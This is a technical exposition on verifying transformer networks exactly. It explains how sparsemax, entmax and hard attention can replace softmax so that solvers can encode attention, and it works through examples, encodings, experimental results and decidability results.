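The verifiers in the last two sections all approximate the exponential inside attention. A designer who can train a new model can instead remove the exponential by replacing softmax with a function that a solver can represent exactly. Sparsemax is the usual choice. Like softmax, it produces nonnegative weights that sum to one, but it is piecewise-linear.

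The model has to be trained or retrained with the new function, because sparsemax and softmax can differ a lot. For two keys whose scores differ by 1, softmax gives the higher-scoring key a weight of 0.731 and sparsemax gives it 1. A proof about a sparsemax model therefore does not apply to a softmax model with the same trained matrices.

### Sparsemax as a projection

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, defined sparsemax as the set of weights closest to the scores. Given scores s₁, …, sₙ, it returns the p₁, …, pₙ that minimize

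(p₁ − s₁)² + … + (pₙ − sₙ)²

subject to pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1. In geometric terms, it projects the scores onto the set of probability vectors. The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

pᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − τ)

Only one value of τ makes the weights sum to one. To find it, sort the scores from largest to smallest and take the largest k for which 1 + k × (the k-th score) exceeds the sum of the first k scores. Those k keys get positive weights, and τ is (the sum of their scores − 1) / k.

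For the scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.5), the test passes for k = 1 (2.0 > 1.0) and k = 2 (2.2 > 1.6) but fails for k = 3 (−0.5 < 1.1). The threshold is therefore (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, and the sparsemax weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0), whereas softmax gives about (0.53, 0.35, 0.12). The squared distance from the scores is 0.43 for the sparsemax weights and about 0.66 for the softmax weights.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the output of softmax or sparsemax, and neither gives a lower-scoring key more weight than a higher-scoring one. But softmax gives every key some weight, while sparsemax gives none to keys with scores at or below the threshold. If one key's score is at least 1 higher than every other, sparsemax gives it all the weight.

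### Why sparsemax is piecewise-linear

Once we know which keys have positive weights, the formula for τ is linear in the scores, and so is every weight. In the example, the first two keys share the weight:

p₁ = (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2,  p₂ = (1 + s₂ − s₁)/2,  p₃ = 0

These formulas hold as long as s₁ and s₂ differ by at most 1 and s₃ is at most (s₁ + s₂ − 1)/2. These conditions are linear too, so they describe a flat-sided region. With n keys there are 2ⁿ − 1 such regions, one for each non-empty set of keys that can share the weight.

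A small perturbation may keep the scores inside a single region. If each score in the example can move by up to 0.3 in either direction, the first two keys still share all the weight, and the three formulas above are exact for every allowed combination of scores. The verifier then needs no relaxation or yes/no variables for this sparsemax, whereas softmax is curved however small the perturbation is.

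However, sparsemax can be more sensitive than softmax. When two or more keys share the weight, some small changes to the scores change the sparsemax weights by the same Euclidean distance. Nair proved that softmax weights change by at most half as much as the scores. Whether a trained sparsemax model is more sensitive depends on the scores it learns, since training could compensate by making them smaller.

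### The entmax family

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, showed that softmax and sparsemax belong to one family, which they called entmax. Each member chooses the weights that maximize the weighted average of the scores plus a bonus for spreading the weight out. A number α determines the bonus:

(the sum of pⱼ − pⱼ^α over all keys j) / (α(α − 1))

For α = 2, this is half the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and the result is sparsemax. As α approaches 1, the bonus approaches the usual entropy, the sum of −pⱼ ln pⱼ, and the result approaches softmax. For any α above 1, the weights again come from a threshold:

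pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so each weight is (score/2 − threshold)², or zero if score/2 is below the threshold. The table gives the results for the running example.

| Function | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.528 | 0.354 | 0.118 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.639 | 0.359 | 0.002 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

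If the third score falls from −0.5 to −0.6, its weight under 1.5-entmax becomes exactly zero. The threshold is then −0.3, and the other two weights are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36.

It is tempting to call 1.5-entmax piecewise quadratic, but this is true only if the threshold counts as a separate variable. The threshold depends on the scores through a square root. For two keys whose scores differ by t, with t between −2 and 2, the first weight is

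1/2 + t√(8 − t²)/8

This is a curve, so no finite set of linear constraints and binary variables can describe it exactly, but quadratic constraints can. The encoding defines uᵢ = max(0, sᵢ/2 − τ) for each key, sets pᵢ = uᵢ², and requires the weights to sum to one. This avoids an explicit square root.

When α is strictly between 1 and 2, the exponent is above 1, so the function is curved. Therefore, in the range from softmax (α = 1) to sparsemax (α = 2), only sparsemax fits the linear constraints of a MILP. However, *The Explanation Game* (2020) calls α = 1.5 a popular choice and cites its success in translation and word inflection.

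### An exact encoding that sorts the scores

In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues turn the sorting procedure for sparsemax into constraints. The scores are unknowns in the verification problem, so their order is unknown too, and the solver has to choose it. For n keys, the encoding works as follows:

1. An n by n grid of yes/no variables, with exactly one "yes" in each row and column, rearranges the scores. Further constraints require the rearranged list to run from largest to smallest.
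2. For each position k in the sorted list, the encoding computes ρₖ, which is 1 plus k times the k-th score minus the sum of the first k scores. A yes/no variable ζₖ records whether ρₖ is positive.
3. The sum of the ζ variables is the number of keys with positive weights. Dividing the sum of those keys' scores, minus 1, by this number gives the threshold.
4. Each weight is the larger of zero and its score minus the threshold.

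For the scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.5), the values of ρ are 1, 0.6 and −1.6, so the ζ variables are 1, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 0.3, as before.

The second step needs constants large enough not to exclude any valid case but small enough to help the solver. Liao and colleagues prove that ρₖ lies between 1 − (k − 1)r and 1, where r is the width of the range containing all the scores. If the lower limit is positive, the encoding needs no constraint to rule out ζₖ = 1. For example, if ten scores all lie within 0.1 of each other, the lower limit for k = 10 is 0.1, so all ten keys always have positive weights.

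The published constraints require ρₖ to be at most 0 when ζₖ is 0 and at least 10⁻⁶ when ζₖ is 1. This excludes every input that puts ρₖ strictly between 0 and 10⁻⁶, so the solver would miss any counterexample among those inputs. Replacing 10⁻⁶ with 0 closes the gap without causing errors, because both values of ζₖ give the same weights when ρₖ is exactly 0. The gap is unlikely to have affected the results below, since solvers usually have numerical tolerances of about this size.

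### An exact encoding with one variable per key

Sorting creates unnecessary cases for sparsemax. If the same three keys share the weight, all six orders of those keys lead to the same linear formula. The optimality conditions of the projection, which Martins and Astudillo use to prove the threshold formula, give a smaller encoding. Under these conditions, each key has either a nonnegative weight of sᵢ − τ, or a weight of zero and a score no higher than τ. A single binary variable bᵢ for each key can encode which case holds.

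The following constraints are derived here from those conditions, not taken from a published verifier:

pᵢ ≥ 0,  pᵢ ≥ sᵢ − τ,  pᵢ ≤ bᵢ,  pᵢ ≤ sᵢ − τ + Mᵢ(1 − bᵢ)

together with p₁ + … + pₙ = 1. The constant Mᵢ is the highest value that any score can reach minus the lowest value that sᵢ can reach. This is large enough because τ is always below the highest score.

These are the ReLU constraints from the first section, applied to sᵢ − τ, except that τ is an unknown shared by all the keys. The weight is sᵢ − τ when bᵢ is 1 and zero when bᵢ is 0.

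In the example, choosing b = (1, 0, 0) makes the first weight 1 and so τ = 0, but the constraints forbid the second score, 0.6, from exceeding this threshold. Choosing (1, 1, 1) gives τ ≈ 0.033 and a negative third weight. Only (1, 1, 0) works, with τ = 0.3.

For ten keys, the two encodings compare as follows:

| | Sorting | One variable per key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no variables | 100 for the order, 10 for ζ, 10 for the final maximum | 10 |
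| Other variables, besides the scores | 31 | 11 |
| Possible cases | about 36 million | 1,023 |
| Products of variables | Yes | None |

The 31 other variables are the sorted scores, the values of ρ, the threshold and the weights. The sorting encoding has 10! possible orders, each with ten possible numbers of positive weights, and the second encoding has one case for each non-empty set of keys. The sorting encoding multiplies yes/no variables by scores, and the threshold by the number of positive weights. A solver can rewrite both kinds of product with linear constraints, because one factor takes only finitely many values.

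Problems with fewer variables are usually easier to solve, but solving time also depends on how tight the constraints are before the solver has fixed any binary variables. Only a timing test would show how much the smaller encoding helps.

Bounds on the scores can reduce the size of either encoding. Liao and colleagues compute an interval for each sparsemax weight by the method described earlier for softmax weights. The intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1. In the encoding with one variable per key, a positive lower bound on the weight fixes bᵢ at 1, and an upper bound of zero fixes it at 0.

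### The products that remain

With an exact encoding of sparsemax, the attention head still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. The complete layer therefore needs a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), and finding its exact worst case can still be NP-hard.

The number of these products depends on how much of the input can change. Liao and colleagues verify a model with ten input positions and two heads, with keys and values of length 4, and let only the last position vary. In the scores, both factors then vary only where the last position attends to itself, which gives 4 products per head. In the output, each of the ten queries has a varying weight on the last position, which is multiplied by that position's four value entries, giving 40 products per head. The total for both heads is 88, compared with 1,600 if all ten positions could vary.

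Solvers typically enclose such a product between planes like those in the earlier sections, then split the ranges of the two factors until the error falls below a tolerance. The answer is therefore exact only to within that tolerance.

Because the layer already needs quadratic constraints, an exact verifier could also handle 1.5-entmax. This would add one squared term for each key-query pair, so the problem would grow but remain an MIQCP. Sparsemax has a clearer advantage when the values are fixed and the scores are linear in the input, because a MILP can then encode the head.

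### The lane-departure experiment

Liao and colleagues tested their encoding on a lane-departure warning model, which predicts whether a car will leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all, and how soon. The data come from drone recordings of German motorways. Each input covers one second in ten time steps, with 14 features per step, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed and acceleration, and the estimated time to collision with nearby vehicles.

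The networks have about 1,600 neurons. The table gives the classification accuracy of transformers with each attention function. "Without division" refers to the simplified layer normalization that Shi and colleagues used in 2020.

| Normalization | Sparsemax, 1 layer | Softmax, 1 layer | Sparsemax, 2 layers | Softmax, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.01% | 98.01% | 98.50% | 98.55% |
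| Without division | 98.31% | 97.95% | 98.52% | 98.61% |
| None | 98.34% | 98.21% | 98.54% | 98.64% |

Sparsemax did at least as well as softmax with one layer and slightly worse with two. The largest difference was 0.36 percentage points. These are the best results from training, without a measure of variation between runs, so they show only that sparsemax does not do much worse than softmax on this task.

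To verify the one-layer sparsemax model without division, they used a solver to search for the smallest change to the last time step that makes the model predict the wrong class. The problem had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. About 2,200 of those variables are for sorting and counting, because two heads with ten queries each make 20 sparsemaxes, and each sparsemax needs 110. An encoding with one binary variable per key would need 200 for the same 20 sparsemaxes.

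The interval bounds on the weights reduced the solving time, as did dividing the search by distance. The solver first looks for a counterexample that changes the input by at most 0.01, then for one between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Each step gives the solver narrower ranges, and the search can stop at the first step that contains a counterexample.

| Method | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
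| Plain encoding | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| With bounds on the weights | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| With steps of 0.01 | 794 s | 1,557 s |
| With steps of 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| With bounds and steps of 0.005 | 297 s | 1,413 s |
| With bounds and steps of 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |

The mean time fell by a factor of more than ten, from 2,367 to 223 seconds. The true improvement may be larger, because the plain encoding reached the one-hour limit on some inputs. However, the test used only five inputs, and the factor could easily differ on another five. The best step size also depended on whether the solver had the bounds, and with steps of 0.005, adding the bounds made the search slightly slower.

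### Transformers against plain networks

Liao and colleagues then compared transformers with plain ReLU networks of similar size, in which another small network replaces the attention. They measured each perturbation as the sum of the absolute changes to the features and left the yes/no features unchanged.

In the first comparison, one network of each type received the same 60 inputs. The transformer tolerated a larger perturbation than the other network on 26 inputs and a smaller one on 32, with two ties. Chance alone would often produce a split that uneven.

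The second comparison used five networks of each type, with 20 inputs per network and a perturbation limit of 0.01. The solver proved robustness in all 100 plain-network cases but only 69 of the 100 transformer cases. In the other 31, the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction averaged 0.0041. This is much stronger evidence of a difference, although the 31 failures are not independent because they come from only five trained transformers.

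On this task, the plain networks were more robust than the transformer but less accurate, at 97.46% against 98.31% in the first comparison.

The experiment verified no softmax models, so it does not show whether softmax transformers would have been more or less robust than the sparsemax ones. Either sparsemax's higher sensitivity or attention itself might explain part of the gap. The experiment also does not show how much precision the exact encoding gains over a relaxation. Running the relaxations from the earlier sections on softmax versions of these models, with the same inputs and time limit, would help answer both questions. Liao and colleagues caution that the networks are small and that all the results come from one dataset.

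### What the replacement costs in accuracy

The first accuracy results for sparsemax attention predate transformers. Martins and Astudillo used it in a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, and trained the network to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on the test set was 82.20% with sparsemax and 82.08% with softmax, but on the development set softmax was ahead, with 82.86% against 82.52%.

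Peters and colleagues varied the attention function and the output function separately. One task was to produce an inflected word, such as "drawn", from its base form and a description of the required form. The table gives the accuracy of recurrent networks on this task, trained on the larger of two training sets and averaged over three runs.

| Output function | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
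|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.15% | 92.32% | 90.98% |
| 1.5-entmax | 94.36% | 94.44% | 94.05% |
| Sparsemax | 94.59% | 94.47% | 94.32% |

They report gains over softmax models, but on this training set the gains came from replacing softmax at the output. Sparsemax attention lowered accuracy by 2.2 points with a softmax output and by about 0.3 points with the other outputs. With the smaller training set and a softmax output, sparsemax attention raised accuracy from 82.55% to 83.13%.

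Slowness was a reason to avoid these functions in larger models. A program has to find the threshold before it can compute any weight, either by sorting the scores or by repeated approximation. *AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) presents a faster search for the threshold and GPU code that skips blocks of zero weights. For 1.5-entmax, the search reaches machine precision in 3 steps instead of 23. The paper reports speeds close to those of FlashAttention-2, a highly optimized program for softmax attention, and sometimes higher when most weights are zero.

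This also matters for verification because the encodings above describe the exact threshold. If the deployed program stops its search early, its weights differ slightly from those in the proof, so the verifier has to allow for that error as well as rounding.

Recent interest in entmax comes mainly from work on long texts. Softmax gives some weight to every irrelevant key, and these small amounts add up. If one key scores 5 and 999 others score 0, softmax gives the first only 13% of the weight. Sparsemax and 1.5-entmax both give it all the weight, however many keys score 0.

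Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained language models with 420 million weights on texts of 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On scientific papers of 2,000 tokens, perplexity was 17.10 with softmax and 16.85 with entmax. At 16,000 tokens, eight times the training length, it was 12.71 with softmax and 10.07 with entmax. On short tasks, entmax was more accurate than softmax at predicting the last word of a passage (32.1% against 30.9%) but less accurate on questions about everyday physical situations (63.6% against 65.1%).

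These results support entmax but do not cover sparsemax. Vasylenko and colleagues report using α = 1.5 for their synthetic tasks. ASEntmax, the best model in most of their tests, is harder to encode than plain entmax. It multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ, where n is the length of the text and the model computes β and γ from the input. For fixed n, (log n)^γ is exponential in γ, so a verifier again has to approximate an exponential, as well as handle another product of varying quantities.

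The most direct evidence on sparsemax at a larger scale comes from *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), which trained versions of GPT-2 small with sparsemax on web text. In some versions, Somani also replaced the curved activation function with LeakyReLU, a piecewise-linear function that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. In one version, Somani then removed layer normalization by gradually replacing each division with division by a constant over 5,000 further training steps.

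| Model | Loss on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 3.134 | 53.0 |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 | 55.7 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 57.2 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalization removed | 3.206 | 52.5 |

Sparsemax raised the loss by 0.063, which corresponds to about 6.5% higher perplexity. All three changes together raised perplexity by about 7.4%. These increases are modest, and the comparison does not show whether they would grow or shrink in a larger model. The better result on Wikipedia text in the last row comes from a single run and may reflect the extra training.

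In return, the model has no exponentials, curved activations or division by a varying quantity, but Somani still found direct encodings intractable because of the two kinds of product in attention. The paper's GPT-2-scale proof therefore covers a small circuit without sparsemax, in which a short program replaces the attention head. The program uses the identity and order of the tokens to choose positions, so the attention weights are constants for a given prompt and the products become linear. The circuit decides whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts.

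## Replacing softmax with hard attention

Hard attention gives all the weight to the key with the highest score, however small its lead, whereas sparsemax does so only if the lead is at least 1. Because hard attention either selects or ignores each key, it removes the product of weights and values, one of the two products that a sparsemax verifier has to handle. But the head's output can jump when the scores change slightly, and the model is harder to train.

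### Tied scores

The scores (3, 7, 4, 7) have two highest entries, so hard attention needs a rule for ties. Lin and Barcelo (2025) describe the two common versions in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*. Unique-hard attention selects the leftmost of the tied keys, while average-hard attention splits the weight equally among them. Some papers also use a rightmost version of unique-hard attention.

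| Function | Weights for the scores (3, 7, 4, 7) |
|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484) |
| Leftmost-hard | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Rightmost-hard | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Average-hard | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) |

Ties can be common. If a model has no information about position, a word that appears twice has the same key both times, so its two scores in the first layer are always equal. The rule for handling ties is therefore part of the model, and a proof has to account for it.

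All the hard versions depend only on the ranking of the scores. Neither dividing every score by √d nor taking the exponential changes that ranking, so a verifier can skip both steps.

### One yes/no variable per key

The encoding follows directly from the definition. Let bⱼ be 1 if the head selects key j and 0 otherwise, let m be the highest score, and let o be the output. For every key j, require

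m ≥ sⱼ,  m ≤ sⱼ + Mⱼ(1 − bⱼ)

vⱼ − R(1 − bⱼ) ≤ o ≤ vⱼ + R(1 − bⱼ)

together with b₁ + … + bₙ = 1. Mⱼ is the highest value that any score can reach minus the lowest value that sⱼ can reach, and R is the width of a range that contains all the values. If bⱼ is 1, the first line forces sⱼ to be the highest score and the second forces the output to equal vⱼ. If bⱼ is 0, the upper limit on m and both limits on o are too loose to matter. When the values are vectors, the second line applies to each entry.

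The output of hard attention equals one of the values, and linear constraints can express that choice. The encoding therefore doesn't need to multiply weights by values, as a sparsemax encoding must.

With hard attention in place of softmax, the only remaining difficulty is the product of query and key. If the query is fixed, the scores are linear in the input and a MILP can encode the whole attention layer. If both query and key vary, the layer still needs quadratic constraints, and the hardness that Ataei traces to the scores remains.

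In the lane-departure model from the previous section, hard attention would remove 80 of the 88 products of varying quantities. It would need 200 yes/no variables, as many as the smaller of the two sparsemax encodings.

When keys tie, these constraints let the solver select any one of them, so they cover both leftmost and rightmost selection. To cover average-hard attention too, the verifier can allow several bⱼ to be 1 and replace the second line with the condition that the sum of bⱼ(o − vⱼ) over all keys is 0. Each term multiplies a 0/1 variable by a bounded quantity, so linear constraints can still express it.

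### A two-key example

Suppose the query is fixed and the input is a single number x between 0 and 1. The first key has score 0.5 and value 1. The second has score x and value 3x − 1. The property to prove is that the output is always positive.

Separate intervals cannot prove the property. The second key's score can reach 1, so hard attention may select that key, whose value can be as low as −1.

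In the encoding, the scores give M₁ = 0.5 and M₂ = 1, and the values lie between −1 and 2, so R is 3. The negated property is o ≤ 0. The solver has two cases to check:

- If b₁ = 1, then m ≤ 0.5, so x is at most 0.5. The output is 1, which contradicts o ≤ 0.
- If b₂ = 1, then m ≤ x, so x is at least 0.5. The output is 3x − 1, which is at least 0.5, again a contradiction.

Both cases fail, so the answer is "unsat" and the property holds. The solver has to split into cases because, if b₁ and b₂ could both be 0.5, the constraints would allow x = 0 with an output of −0.5.

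The tie at x = 0.5 matters only for a property right at the boundary. At that point, the output is 1 under leftmost selection, 0.5 under rightmost and 0.75 under averaging. A requirement that the output stay strictly above 0.5 holds under leftmost selection, because the second key is selected only when x is above 0.5, but fails under rightmost selection at exactly x = 0.5. The encoding allows both choices, so the verifier would report x = 0.5 as a counterexample whichever of the two rules the model uses. Running the model would show whether the counterexample is real.

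As with sparsemax, a proof for this head does not apply to the softmax version. At x = 0, softmax gives the second key 38% of the weight, so the output is 0.245 instead of 1.

### Jumps in the output

Suppose two keys have values of 0 and 10 and scores of 1.000 and 0.999. Hard attention outputs 0, but if the second score rises by 0.002, it outputs 10. The same change moves a softmax head's output by about 0.005. Because its output can jump when the highest-scoring key changes, hard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, unlike softmax and sparsemax.

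A verifier can handle the jump by splitting the problem into cases according to which key has the highest score, since each case then has a single output. Splitting the input region into smaller boxes does not help near a crossing, because any box with the crossing in its interior, however small, contains inputs that give 0 and inputs that give 10.

Hard attention is easier to verify than softmax when the same key has the top score across the whole input set. This is guaranteed if each score can move by at most δ and the top score leads by more than 2δ. The verifier can then fix every yes/no variable in advance, and the head copies that key's value, whereas softmax weights would still vary with the scores.

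Hard attention can also make a model more sensitive to single words in a long text. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2020 result about softmax transformers whose parameters and position information stay bounded as the text grows. In these transformers, changing one of n input symbols changes any output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In an average-hard transformer, the change need not shrink. For example, if 1,000 words all have score 0 and a substitution raises one score to 1, softmax gives that word 0.27% of the weight, while hard attention gives it all of the weight.

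The rounding differences described earlier also matter more here. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that these differences affect the dot products in attention heads, and under hard attention a difference in the last digit of a score can make a head select a different value. A verifier can allow for this by adding a small tolerance to the upper limit on m, so that any key whose score is close to the highest can be selected.

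### How close softmax comes to hard attention

Dividing the scores by a temperature T below 1 before softmax concentrates the weight on the highest score. Suppose the top score leads every other score by at least g. In the constant lower bound on softmax from earlier sections, each of the other n − 1 keys then adds at most exp(−g/T) to the denominator, so the top key's weight is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−g/T))

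For 50 keys, a gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the other keys add at most 49 × 0.0000454, or about 0.0022, so the top key gets at least about 0.998 of the weight. The table gives the bound for other temperatures with the same gap.

| Temperature | 50 keys | 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.752 | 0.129 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.957 |
| 0.05 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |

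If the top key has weight 1 − ε, the output differs from that key's value by at most ε times the largest distance between that value and any other key's value. With values between 0 and 10, the 50-key example has an error of at most 0.022 at a temperature of 0.1.

A later layer can sometimes remove the error completely. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, observe that a weight above 2/3 on the selected key is enough if the values can only be 1, 0 or −1. The output then stays above 1/3 when the selected value is 1 and strictly between −1/3 and 1/3 when it is 0, so thresholding at 1/3 and −1/3 recovers the selected value. For 50 keys and a gap of 1, this works at any temperature below about 0.218.

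When several keys tie for the top score, softmax gives them equal weights at every temperature, so its limit is average-hard attention. To imitate rightmost selection, Yang and colleagues add a small bonus that grows with position. When there are n keys and the top score exceeds every lower score by at least 1, they add j/(2n) to the score of key j and multiply the result by 2cn, where c is at least 1. For example, the scores (3, 7, 4, 7) become (3.125, 7.25, 4.375, 7.5) before the multiplication. With c = 3, the fourth key then leads the second by 6 and gets 99.75% of the weight. For any number of keys, the output error is at most 4exp(−c) times the largest absolute value.

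Errors are harder to control across several layers. Yang and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the error of one layer. The first part is the error from using softmax, which shrinks quickly as the temperature T falls. The second is the error already in the layer's input, multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/T. They show that a suitable temperature always exists for texts of a given length, but the constants in their bound grow exponentially with the number of layers.

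The proof relies on the input being text. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so there is a smallest nonzero gap between the top score and the next different score. If a word embedding or a pixel can vary continuously, two scores may cross, and the gap shrinks to zero near the crossing. In that case, no single temperature keeps softmax close to hard attention on the whole input set.

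### Training when the gradient is zero

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the error. With hard attention, a small change in the scores usually leaves every attention weight the same, so the derivative of the weights with respect to the scores is zero except at a tie, where it does not exist. The value matrix still receives a useful gradient, but the query and key matrices receive none through the hard-attention head.

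Training methods get around this in several ways. One is the straight-through estimate, which computes the output with hard attention and the gradient with softmax. For scores of (1, 0) and values of 0 and 10, the head outputs 0, and the true derivative with respect to the second score is 0. Training instead uses the softmax derivative, which is about 1.97. This has the right sign, since raising the second score far enough would raise the output, but it is not the gradient of the function the model computes.

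Another method adds Gumbel noise, −ln(−ln U), to each score, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the head then selects the key with the highest noisy score, the probability of selecting each key equals its original softmax weight. For scores of (1, 0), the head selects the first key 73.1% of the time, so it also selects the second key sometimes during training. Selecting a key still has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the selection with a softmax of the noisy scores at some temperature.

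Training usually starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. For the scores (1, 0) without noise, the derivative of the first weight with respect to its score is 0.197 at a temperature of 1 but only about 0.0005 at 0.1. Starting at a low temperature would therefore bring back the original problem.

Reinforcement learning avoids differentiating through the selection. The head picks a key at random according to the softmax weights, and training makes choices that led to lower error more likely. The resulting gradient estimates are correct on average for the randomized model, but individual estimates are noisy. A model with many heads makes many choices before it produces one answer, so it is hard to tell which choices helped.

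Switching a model from softmax to hard attention after training changes the function it computes. At a temperature of 0.1, two scores that differ by 0.01 get softmax weights of about 0.525 and 0.475, and hard attention changes these to 1 and 0. The proof and the accuracy test should therefore both use the hard model.

### Transformers that convert into programs

The most developed use of trained hard attention comes from research on making models readable. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train transformers that they can convert into Python code. An earlier tool, Tracr, does the reverse by compiling programs into transformer weights. These programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match those of a transformer.

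*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) summarizes the two constraints that make the conversion possible. The model keeps each variable in its own part of the vectors that pass between layers, and each query in a categorical attention head selects exactly one key. During training, gradient descent adjusts a probability distribution over discrete weights. Afterwards, Friedman and colleagues take the most likely weights and switch to argmax attention. Each head becomes a function that returns 0 or 1 for every pair of query and key values. For example, it could return 1 when the key's position is one less than the query's, so that the head reads the previous word.

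A categorical variable with ten possible values is a list of ten yes/no variables, exactly one of which is 1. This removes the last bilinear term from the verification problem. The product z of two yes/no variables q and k satisfies

z ≤ q,  z ≤ k,  z ≥ q + k − 1,  z ≥ 0

and these constraints determine z exactly. A MILP can therefore encode categorical attention even when the query varies. The models also have a numerical form of attention for tasks such as counting, but Friedman and colleagues restrict it so that its outputs are integers within a fixed range.

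They tested the method on algorithmic problems such as sorting and matching brackets, and on language tasks such as finding names in text. They report performance on par with standard transformers of similar size. The models are small, and for synthetic tasks with fewer than 100 symbols they use a fixed yes/no code for each symbol instead of trained embeddings. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how much performance a large language model would lose with hard attention.

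A later study, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), tests each model's soft training version, its hard neural version and the extracted program separately, because the three may give different answers. At high temperatures, for instance, a soft head can read a mixture of several variables, while the hard head must select one. A proof about the extracted program therefore covers the neural network only if someone has also shown that the two agree.

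Ordinary transformers sometimes come close to hard attention without special training. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) cites findings that trained models often focus on very few positions. On a bracket-matching task, the second layer learned what was effectively unique-hard attention. Replacing softmax in such a head might reduce accuracy only slightly, but a head that spreads its weight over many words would lose most of its information.

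No published work seems to exactly verify a trained hard-attention transformer. The closest work, described in the previous section, is *Are Transformers More Robust?*, which verifies sparsemax models, and Somani's proof about a circuit in which a program replaces attention. A useful first experiment would be to train the lane-departure model with hard attention and compare its accuracy, robustness and solving time with those of the sparsemax version.

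### Which texts a hard-attention transformer can recognize

Every query so far has assumed a fixed input length. For some hard-attention transformers, an algorithm can answer a question about inputs of every length at once. In the theory, a transformer is a device that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, and the goal is to determine which sets of strings, called languages, transformers can recognize.

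Yang, Chiang and Angluin study unique-hard attention with strict masking, where a position can attend only to positions on one side of it and never to itself. They prove that without position embeddings these transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are those that can be built from single symbols using concatenation, union ("or") and complement ("not"), without an operator for unlimited repetition. For example, the language consisting of the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because it contains exactly the strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. The language of all strings with an even number of a's is not star-free.

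The star-free languages are also the ones that linear temporal logic can describe. Its formulas are statements about each position in a string, such as "there was a # earlier, and every symbol since then has been b". A hard-attention head with rightmost tie-breaking can check that statement by scoring each earlier symbol 0 if it is b and 1 otherwise, then checking whether the selected symbol is #.

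At the last position of the string #bb#, the three earlier symbols have scores (1, 0, 0), so the head selects the first # and the statement is true. In #ba#, the scores are (1, 0, 1). The tie rule selects the a, which is not #, so the statement is false. Leftmost selection would have picked the # and given the wrong answer.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that hard-attention transformers can recognize a smaller class of languages when positions can attend to themselves, and a larger class when the model has position embeddings or more layers. But no position embedding lets unique-hard attention decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, or more a's than b's. Lin and Barcelo explain this by showing that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can simulate these transformers. Such circuits are known to be unable to solve either problem.

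Average-hard attention can easily compare the number of a's with the number of b's. If all the scores tie, with a value of 1 for each a and 0 for each b, the head outputs the fraction of a's, and a later layer checks whether it is above one half. The tie rule therefore affects which functions a model can compute, as well as its output in rare cases.

### Verification for inputs of every length

Because unique-hard transformers correspond to temporal logic, two basic questions about them are decidable. The first, non-emptiness, is whether a transformer accepts any string. If the transformer accepts exactly the forbidden inputs, a negative answer proves safety for inputs of every length. The second, equivalence, is whether two transformers accept the same strings. A positive answer would show, for example, that a smaller model can replace a larger one.

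Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve them using memory exponential in the transformer's size, and they are as hard as any problem solvable that way. Under standard assumptions, the worst case takes doubly exponential time. The algorithm for non-emptiness translates the transformer into a temporal-logic formula, which may be exponentially larger, then uses a known method to check whether any string satisfies it.

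The proof of hardness uses the fact that a small transformer can check a very long calculation. For example, it can accept only strings that contain the blocks 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, separated by #. At each #, an attention head finds the previous # and checks that the block has increased by one. With n-digit blocks, an accepted string must contain 2ⁿ of them. Stacking such counters in rows gives transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is a number with 309 digits, so testing short strings would never find an accepted one.

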